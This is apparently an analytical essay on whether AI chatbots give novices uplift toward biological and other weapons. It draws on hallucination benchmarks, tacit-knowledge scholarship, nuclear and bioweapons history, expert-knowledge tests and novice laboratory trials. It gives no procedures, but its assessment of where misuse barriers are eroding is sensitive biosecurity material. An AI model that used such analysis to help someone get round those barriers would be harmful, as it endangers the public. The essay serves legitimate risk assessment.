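A chatbot that lacks an answer can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, and calls the result the "hallucination rate". In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

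Artificial Analysis defines this last rate in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets most facts wrong. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly.

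Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the whole test. The same percentages can be calculated for two other models. Argon's share of correct answers was 10 points lower than Carbon's. Claude Opus 5.5's percentages come from its hallucination rate and its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

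| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

(Rounded, so the rows may not add up to exactly 100%.)

With 20 questions of this difficulty, a user of Argon could expect nine or ten right answers, probably no wrong ones, and about ten gaps to fill from other sources. A user of Opus 5.5 could expect 13 right answers and three or four wrong ones that look just like the right ones. Opus 5.5 gives more correct information, but Argon's user has a much better idea of what is still missing.

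Developers have good reasons to stop models from guessing, since wrong answers also mislead patients, students and programmers. But a model that guesses less can become more useful to an attacker even if it learns no new facts, because the attacker wastes less time on wrong answers.

The rates depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis measured Argon at 15% in September, before it revised the questions (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first posted a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra that month, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. A reader who saw only the 2% would have a very different idea of the model from one who saw only the 50%.

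None of these figures measures knowledge of weapons. The firm's test consists of separate factual questions, not procedures, and the firm removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Putting the 17% for Opus 5.5 into the cake formula would be a mistake, because most steps in an ordinary procedure are easier than the remaining questions.

### False statements and trained readers

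Training in a subject does not always protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested this with a biological danger that he and other scientists were about to describe publicly for the first time. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Twelve people with graduate training in biology, who did not know about the forthcoming report, had an hour to predict the consequences of a scenario from it. Ten used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 with web search, and two used web search alone.

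On a 100-point scale based on the report, the people with the model averaged 28.5 and the two people without it averaged 43.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and a group of two is far too small to show that the model lowered scores. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same scale, so neither group did clearly better than someone who had copied it.

The errors in the larger group are more informative than its average. The model often made a particular false claim, and participants who believed it then overlooked several things they needed for a good answer. Esvelt observed that they largely accepted what the model first told them.

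Esvelt then questioned the same model himself for 15 minutes, trying not to reveal what he knew, and submitted its summary, which scored about 80. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, repeated its wrong conclusion however often he asked it to explain, and its summary scored 5. Further questions can therefore correct one model but not another. Knowing the answer helped Esvelt avoid irrelevant topics, and he acknowledged that he might have given the models hints.

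The study has other weaknesses. Sonnet 3.5 graded all the answers, including its own summary. The scenario was unusually hard, since all 43 experts behind the published warnings had doubted the danger at first. Participants made a prediction rather than carrying out a procedure. Developers have since replaced both models with much more capable ones.

Even so, the result complicates Bajema and Zarka's point that people need to know a subject to notice a chatbot's mistakes, because general training may not be enough. Esvelt's participants knew biology but not the particular point the model got wrong, and there was no published answer to check it against. On questions like that, errors may hold back trained people as well as novices. In a field with good textbooks, a trained reader can look up a doubtful answer, so errors offer much less protection.

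### How long errors can protect

Wrong instructions have probably stopped some attacks, though nobody knows how many. They protect best when a task is long, when one mistake can ruin it, and when the result gives little clue to what went wrong. This is most true of the most difficult weapons and least true of crude ones, which take fewer steps to make and often fail in obvious ways.

This protection can disappear quickly as accuracy improves. At 95% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Going from 95% to 99% would look like a modest improvement on a test that scores single steps, but the chance of finishing the whole task would rise about sixtyfold.

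Progress is uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher one than Argon, though Carbon also got more answers right. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models have become more accurate on laboratory work since mid-2025, and developers have commercial reasons to keep improving them. Developers can't easily make a model reliable for chemistry students while keeping it wrong about dangerous procedures, unless they remove the dangerous knowledge or block questions about it. An old open-weight model will keep its mistakes, as the *Cookbook* did, but an attacker can download a newer one.

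Readers can still make mistakes when the instructions are correct. Suppose a cake recipe has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a baker carries out each step properly 95% of the time. The cake succeeds only about 13% of the time. A perfect recipe raises that to only about 36%.

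## Whether practical skill can be learned from text or conversation

In the last example, a baker with a perfect recipe still failed about two times in three because of mistakes in following it. How many of those mistakes a chatbot could prevent depends on whether people can learn practical skill through words or only through practice. Sceptics who stress practice take the idea of tacit knowledge from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher.

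### The cyclist's formula

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, used the example of a bicycle. Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and some have an entirely wrong idea of it and ride perfectly well. An explanation does exist. A rider who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve on that side, and the radius *r* of the curve should follow

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*,

where *v* is the speed and *α* is the angle of the tilt. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve four times as wide. At twice the tilt, the curve should be half as wide. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly".

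Talking is a large part of how people teach skills, but Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that a lesson succeeds only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. Medical students, for example, can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they need practice at the bedside before they can recognise it in a patient.

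Polanyi thought text could help someone learn a skill. In his 1966 article, he imagined someone who has never seen a car, memorizes a driving manual, and then sits at the wheel and tries to follow it. That person will start learning to drive. He also accepted that studies of an expert's movements can reveal parts of a skill and help with training, although the learner still has to find the knack of putting the parts together. By his argument, someone learning to drive needs a car to practice in but may not need a teacher.

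Polanyi also had a political reason to stress what scientists can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis explains that Polanyi feared government control of science. If only practising researchers had the knowledge science needed, governments should leave them to run it. His motive is a reason to check how far the bicycle example extends, though it doesn't make the example wrong.

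Polanyi believed that apprentices who watch a master unconsciously pick up the rules of the craft, including some that the master doesn't know. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, a paper from the London School of Economics, questions this account on the grounds that people can describe, draw or mime gestures. A learner today can also film their own hands and show the video to a chatbot, though the chatbot may miss the movement that matters.

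### What nobody has written down and what nobody can

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The dispute about chatbots is largely about whether this knowledge can be written down. A chatbot may still work out something that nobody has written down, or learn it from a user, but if it can't be written down, the user has to learn it through practice.

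Harry Collins, another sociologist, divides tacit knowledge into three types by how hard it is to put into words, as Thornton explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. The table applies his terms to cycling.

| Collins's term | Cycling example | What a chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Relational (weak resistance): people could spell it out but haven't | One hire company's brakes grab in the rain | Pass it on, if anyone has mentioned it |
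| Somatic (medium): the body has to learn it | Keeping your balance | Suggest exercises and point out faults while the rider practises |
| Collective (strong): it belongs to a group | What drivers in a particular city expect cyclists to do | Describe some of it, though newcomers learn most of it by riding there |

Relational knowledge can stay unwritten because the people who have it are bad at teaching or don't realise which parts of it are essential, according to Commoncog, a website about expertise. Somebody could write all of it down with enough time and effort, but researchers who study experts often need weeks or months to draw it out of them.

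In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. American laboratories had already built it and published descriptions. No scientist managed to copy it from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with a working laser. One connection in the laser had to be short. Some scientists got this right by copying an existing design, without knowing that the length mattered.

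Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known about the connection. His objection matters for chatbots too, because reading and questioning can't uncover a fact that nobody has noticed, though a single sentence can convey it once somebody has.

How much a chatbot can help therefore depends on why people fail. The baker with a perfect 20-step recipe, who carries out each step properly 95% of the time, has a 36% chance of making a good cake. Suppose a chatbot could prevent every mistake caused by a missing tip but none caused by lack of practice. If missing tips cause four-fifths of the mistakes, the baker's reliability rises to 99% per step and the chance of a good cake rises to 82%. If they cause only one-fifth, the chance rises to 44%. Nobody has published the share of mistakes caused by missing tips for any weapon, and people who disagree about tacit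 knowledge are mostly guessing at it.

### Getting the result without the skill

A person can also get the result of a skill without learning it. In a well-known story from management research, the designers of a home bread-making machine built a master baker's tacit knowledge into the product. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that claim by making bread with and without a machine. They found that the machine mimicked only a few of the baker's actions and that the rest of its success came from other people, whose contributions a master baker wouldn't need.

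The machine made bread even though it hadn't captured the baker's skill. For anyone worried about dangerous products, whether the product can be made matters more than where the skill went. Dennis describes the same change in laboratories. When scientists first used a now-standard method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

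Collins similarly noted that no human can ride a bicycle by using Polanyi's formula for balancing one, but a robot with faster reactions might. He concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that a robot's abilities can't change what a human cyclist knows, which is right as philosophy. But an estimate of danger depends heavily on whether a machine can do the job, and laboratory automation could make some manual skills unnecessary.

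### Why militants still went to training camps

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) disputed the conventional wisdom of the time that Islamist terrorists could train online without camps or practical experience. He distinguished between two kinds of knowledge, using Greek terms. *Techne* is abstract technical knowledge, such as the contents of a bomb-making manual, while *mētis* is practical knowledge that is gained from experience and depends on the situation. He concluded that militants could share plenty of *techne* online, along with religious and ideological material, but that the internet was not much use for spreading *mētis*. He thought this was one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had not made better use of the internet for training.

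His conclusion fits the record of the manuals, but militants may have had other reasons to prefer camps to websites. A camp builds loyalty and lets leaders judge recruits, and the police can monitor a website.

Breivik taught himself to build a bomb the year after Kenney's article appeared, but one persistent man's success doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens. Kenney was also writing about texts that could not respond to their readers. Part of *mētis* is knowing what to do when the situation differs from the manual. A chatbot can help with that if the user describes the situation well, but it can't give the user steady hands or the nerve to continue after something goes wrong.

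### Bombs on paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, used publicly available documents to outline a design for an atomic bomb in a term paper. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret US government project in which a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recruited three young physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons. The laboratory asked them to produce "a credible weapon design" using only unclassified technology.

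Phillips and the three physicists worked on paper, so they didn't have to obtain uranium or plutonium, make parts or test anything. Other physicists could judge whether a design looked plausible, but writers and readers are unlikely to find the mistakes that appear only when people try to build the device.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with American weapons designers to examine how much work lies between a design and a bomb. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, describes how physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the design work to be easy once they had the material. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague for that reason not to join the Los Alamos laboratory, which ended up needing several thousand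 staff.

Attempts to copy the atomic bomb are stronger evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to copy the same bomb, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

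The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had some of the world's most powerful computers and programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that they still needed human judgement. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because later designers would have to rediscover much of the skill.

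Dennis also gives the example of the Livermore laboratory, which the United States decided to set up in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device.

These delays had other causes besides lack of skill. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and Livermore's designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques. The Soviet Union, Britain and Livermore all succeeded in the end. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

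A small group hiding from the police often can't go through years of trial and error, as a government usually can, because each failure uses up money and materials and gives somebody another chance to notice the group. A chatbot that helped such a group avoid half its failures could matter more to it than to a government, provided the group could get the materials.

### Experts who had to travel

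Scholars of biological weapons have found similar problems in programmes with trained staff. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received samples and extensive written procedures, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. The effort took five years, including three spent adapting the procedures to local equipment, conditions and knowledge after the visitors had filled the gaps. The finished weapon differed from the original.

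This is good evidence that written procedures are not enough, since the staff had far more help than any reader of an underground manual. The visitors' contribution is less clear. A good chatbot might have done part of their job if they mainly answered questions, but probably not if they mainly corrected how people worked with their hands. The three further years also suggest a limit on what any teacher can do, because the plant still needed a long period of testing even with help from the weapon's own designers. But the plant was producing weapons for a military programme, and a small group might settle for much less.

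Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people who expect AI to remove the barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that experts could write down. She accepts that some of it becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. But an experiment may also succeed because of habits that a scientist is unaware of having, and that a colleague may unknowingly pick up. A team also knows things that no single member fully knows, and much of that knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. An organisation's culture and division of work can help or hinder learning. People in secret programmes often learn badly, because the measures that prevent detection also keep colleagues apart.

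Kathleen Vogel interviewed working scientists to study cases including a virus that American researchers assembled from synthetic DNA in 2002. She found that the work had depended on hands-on skills that the published account did not convey, although many commentators had taken it as a sign that almost anyone could soon do the same.

Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, take a position between the two sides. They argue that people who discuss bioterrorism often neglect tacit knowledge and understand it poorly, but also that changes in science and technology, especially in communications, have partly eroded the barrier it creates. They published this years before today's chatbots, when researchers could already share videos and ask distant colleagues for advice. If those tools eroded some of the barrier, a tool that answers every question immediately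 could plausibly erode more.

### What a thousand descriptions reveal together

Jogalekar (2026) argues that models can recover unwritten know-how by comparing many descriptions of the same work. One author leaves out a detail that seems too obvious, but another may include it, perhaps after learning it from a mistake.

Suppose one in fifty recipes for a certain dough mentions that it needs less water in humid weather. Someone who reads ten recipes has about an 18% chance of finding the tip, and someone who reads 200 has about a 98% chance. Few people would read 200 recipes, but a model's training data may include thousands. A model might even infer the tip when nobody has stated it, if enough bakers mention both the weather and how their bread turned out.

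This is a good reason to doubt that unwritten knowledge is out of a chatbot's reach. Collins's laser builders might have solved their problem sooner if a model had compared every laboratory's records, but only if those records included the length of the connection. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, so they leave out many useful failures. Comparison also works best in fields where many people write openly. Bajema and Zarka found little data on turning dangerous materials into usable weapons, so a model has less to learn from there.

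Ouagrham-Gormley's reply would apply even if the recovered tips were perfect. In her view, correct instructions are still explicit knowledge, and they don't give the reader laboratory skills or the experience to adjust a procedure to local conditions. This is a strong objection to the claim that a chatbot can replace practice, but a weaker one to the claim that it can make practice much shorter, since someone who knows why the last attempt failed wastes fewer later ones.

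### Asking models what insiders know

Researchers have tried to measure how much of this knowledge models already have. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions that the company wrote with the contractor Gryphon Scientific and never published. Some questions were meant to be so obscure that anyone outside the field would need to know the right people or track down a paper's authors to answer them. Others were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure themselves.

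OpenAI also used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and two sets of short-answer questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. One set adds errors to published procedures. For the other, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures that they had used and that were not available online, with three problems for each. The table compares human experts with several leading models of August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Chinese open-weight models.

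| Test | Type of answer | Human score | Models in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | Multiple choice | Average: 40% | All higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | All above 63%, none above 80% |
| Published procedures with added errors | Short answer | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | All below 42% |
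| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | All lower |

The models beat most experts on multiple-choice questions but fell short when they had to write their own answers. They may have done better on multiple choice because they could rule out bad options without knowing the right answer. The tests also cover different material, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. The short-answer results are more relevant to real laboratory work, because a person in a laboratory doesn't get a list of options.

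The best-known public test is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which has 322 illustrated questions about problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored about 44%. According to Bengio and colleagues, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

Newer results support the same conclusion. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's 2026 tests comfortably beat the median expert on practical laboratory questions. These results don't show how much any model improved, because they come from a different test.

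### What a written answer can prove

These scores seriously weaken the claim that insiders' knowledge is beyond a model's reach. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote questions that outsiders were not supposed to be able to answer, and every model in the comparison did better than most experts with doctorates. A user would get the same help whether the models learned the answers from obscure texts, as Jogalekar's argument suggests, or worked them out.

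But a question with a written answer can test only knowledge that someone has put into writing. A model could answer every question about balance correctly, and its user might still be unable to ride a bicycle. In Collins's terms, written tests measure relational knowledge well but somatic knowledge hardly at all.

Virologists who average 22% on questions about their own speciality can still run experiments. When they don't know why something failed, they look at it again, ask a colleague or try something else, and a written test measures little of that. Outscoring them therefore doesn't make a model a better virologist, though it might make the model useful to one, because it is most likely to supply the odd fact that a specialist lacks.

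The tests also leave out part of what a user has to do. Each TroubleshootingBench question comes from a scientist who knows what went wrong and describes the failed result clearly, whereas a beginner has to notice the problem and decide which details to mention. Suppose a model scores 60% on these well-described problems but would solve none that were badly described. With its help, an expert who describes 95% of problems well and carries out 95% of the solutions properly will fix about 54% of the problems (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95), while a novice who manages 50% and 70% will fix 21%.

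A chatbot can narrow that gap by asking good questions, or by looking at a photograph if it accepts images. A user who tries several suggestions will also do better than these figures imply. A written test can't show how much this helps, because no novice takes part in it. To measure that, researchers have to give novices a model and a laboratory task and count how many finish it.

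## What trials with novices found

RAND's 2024 study tested only planning and found no significant gain from language models. Participants playing attackers drafted plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly higher. Novices' plans had major flaws even when they used a model. The models were public and sometimes refused to help, so the study tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge. Those models are now several generations old.

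In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested untrained people on practical work in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest public one of its kind. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author's account published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

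### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100.

Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their usual safety filters. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

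The five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The last was measuring the amount of some genetic material. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

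Some of these conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to get without arousing suspicion. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. Other conditions made the work harder. Participants couldn't study at home, and they had only eight weeks. The internet group could read forums but couldn't post questions, which would have been the closest substitute for a teacher on the ordinary internet.

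### Nine people finished

The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (P = 0.759).

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least as favourable to the models as this one if they made no difference. Nine people finished. If the models had no effect, each of the nine was about equally likely to have been in either group, and at least four of them would be in the model group about 76% of the time, so this result would be unsurprising.

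But this result would also be fairly unsurprising if the models had helped a good deal. Only nine people finished, and at least eight of them would have had to be in the model group for the difference to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

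Hong and colleagues planned the trial to have 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had much less power than planned. They calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

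Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Five finishers and 71 non-finishers give odds of about 0.07. Doubling those odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. So if models had raised completion to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the improvement almost two-thirds of the time.

The trial found no significant difference, which leaves room for a real one but does rule out some large effects. In a survey taken before the results were known, the median prediction from forecasters and specialists was that 27% of the model group, or about 21 people, would finish. Only four did, and luck is a very poor explanation for a gap that large. For novices using mid-2025 models in these conditions, an effect as large as the specialists expected is very unlikely.

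If success at one core task had nothing to do with success at another, the success rates for the three tasks would predict about 1.5 novices finishing all three with models and 0.9 without. The actual numbers were four with models and five without. Part of this difference comes from the trial's design, because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus. The rest suggests that a few people were good at all three tasks, which an average over all novices doesn't show.

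### Smaller gains along the way

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so these give a clearer view of what models did.

| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
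| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The model group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Keeping cells alive came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant (P = 0.025). This suggests a real effect but isn't conclusive, because the researchers ran several tests without adjusting for how many they ran. Five independent tests of a useless tool would produce at least one "significant" result about 23% of the time.

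People with models also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A group that merely started more tasks would tend to lead at many later steps too.

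The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the 95% interval includes a small reduction in success.

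Biologists have traditionally learned to keep cells alive from a mentor, because the work depends on sterile technique and on recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Yet more than half of the internet group, who had neither a mentor nor a chatbot, succeeded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the assumption that the task would be hard for beginners. It also gives some support to Jia and colleagues, who argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. But success rates on the other core tasks were far lower, so learning this one skill didn't mean people could do the rest.

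### What participants made of the models

The participants with access to language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. This ranking may slightly understate how much the models helped overall, because people who used several may have split their votes among them.

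Heavier use of the models did not predict success with the cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and it is hard to interpret because participants who were struggling may have asked more questions. A higher score on the reasoning test predicted success, but prior experience with biology or with language models did not.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' disappointment doesn't seem to have come from harder work.

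In the DNA task, the language models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong supplies, so participants had good reason to be disappointed. Participants had to choose the pieces and a suitable way to join them before doing anything by hand. The models should have been useful for this step, because a person can do it entirely on a computer.

The original analysis made this problem look small. It counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues later went through the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

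More people appear to have failed because of a bad plan than because of poor work at the bench. In their last attempts, 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, while 17 failed with a workable one. Twelve of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, or 41%, whereas 12 successes out of 56 would suggest that nearly four in five people with a good plan failed at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. That is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But it suggests that a model with more accurate advice could have roughly doubled success at this task without teaching anybody a new manual skill.

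### Ten novices at Los Alamos

A smaller trial had already suggested a gain from using AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day task in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. None had worked in a wet lab before. All ten had the internet, and five of them also had OpenAI's o1 model.

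On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without, and chemical tests confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. Experts gave hints to participants who got stuck, which would have helped both groups and made any difference between them harder to detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study as a pilot and did not claim to have shown that the model helped.

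The researchers' observations are more useful than their totals. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see through a camera and talk. The researchers expected this to suit beginners better than text, but the volunteers found it distracting and mostly used written instructions instead. The chatbot also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, points out that wrong instructions given confidently in a laboratory can waste hours and lead people to improvise unsafely. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

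These volunteers used a chatbot the way people imagine when they compare it to a teacher, with the model watching their work and commenting on it. In early 2025 it was a poor teacher. We can infer little about current models from this episode, but it does show that adding a camera doesn't by itself enable a chatbot to notice what an experienced colleague would.

### A large gain on the computer

A trial published in the same month as Active Site's found much larger gains on tasks people could do at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program,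 did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The accuracy rates differ by a factor of about three and a half. The effect is large by either measure, and the whole interval is well above 1.

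On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory problems on which o3 had outscored most specialists, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists using the internet averaged 22.2%. Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores.

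The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the average of the novices using models. Many novices checked the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. They probably rejected some good answers because they knew too little to tell them from bad ones. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without were right about 35% of the time.

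Models gave no advantage on a set of long virology design tasks. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the central method. They suspect this removed much of what a model could add, because participants had to read the right source but not find it. Sceptics could cite this as a case in which a good document was as useful as a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence than the other results because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

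The trial has other limits. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two public sets online. Most of the question-and-answer results depend on the same ten people. These limits are unlikely to explain a gain from 5% to 17%.

### How both results can be true

People usually reconcile the two trials by saying that models supply knowledge while a laboratory demands skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), from the same University of Virginia blog, concludes that the barriers of knowledge are falling faster than the physical ones. That is probably right, but a lack of manual skill explains only why so few people finished, not why the models' advantage nearly disappeared. If poor technique ruined nine out of ten experiments in both groups, a group with four times as many good plans would still succeed four times as often.

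Time may explain much of it. As an invented example, suppose a beginner needs one crucial piece of understanding and has a 60% chance of getting it each week with a model, but only a 15% chance with the internet alone. After one week, people with models are four times as likely to have it. After eight weeks, nearly all of them have it, but so do 73% of the others, and the ratio has fallen to about 1.4. The real trial shows some of the same pattern. Model users first requested DNA supplies sooner, but both groups got to the correct supplies at similar rates, and the clearest benefit was six days saved on the cells. If so, someone who can work undisturbed for months would gain less from a chatbot than someone in a hurry.

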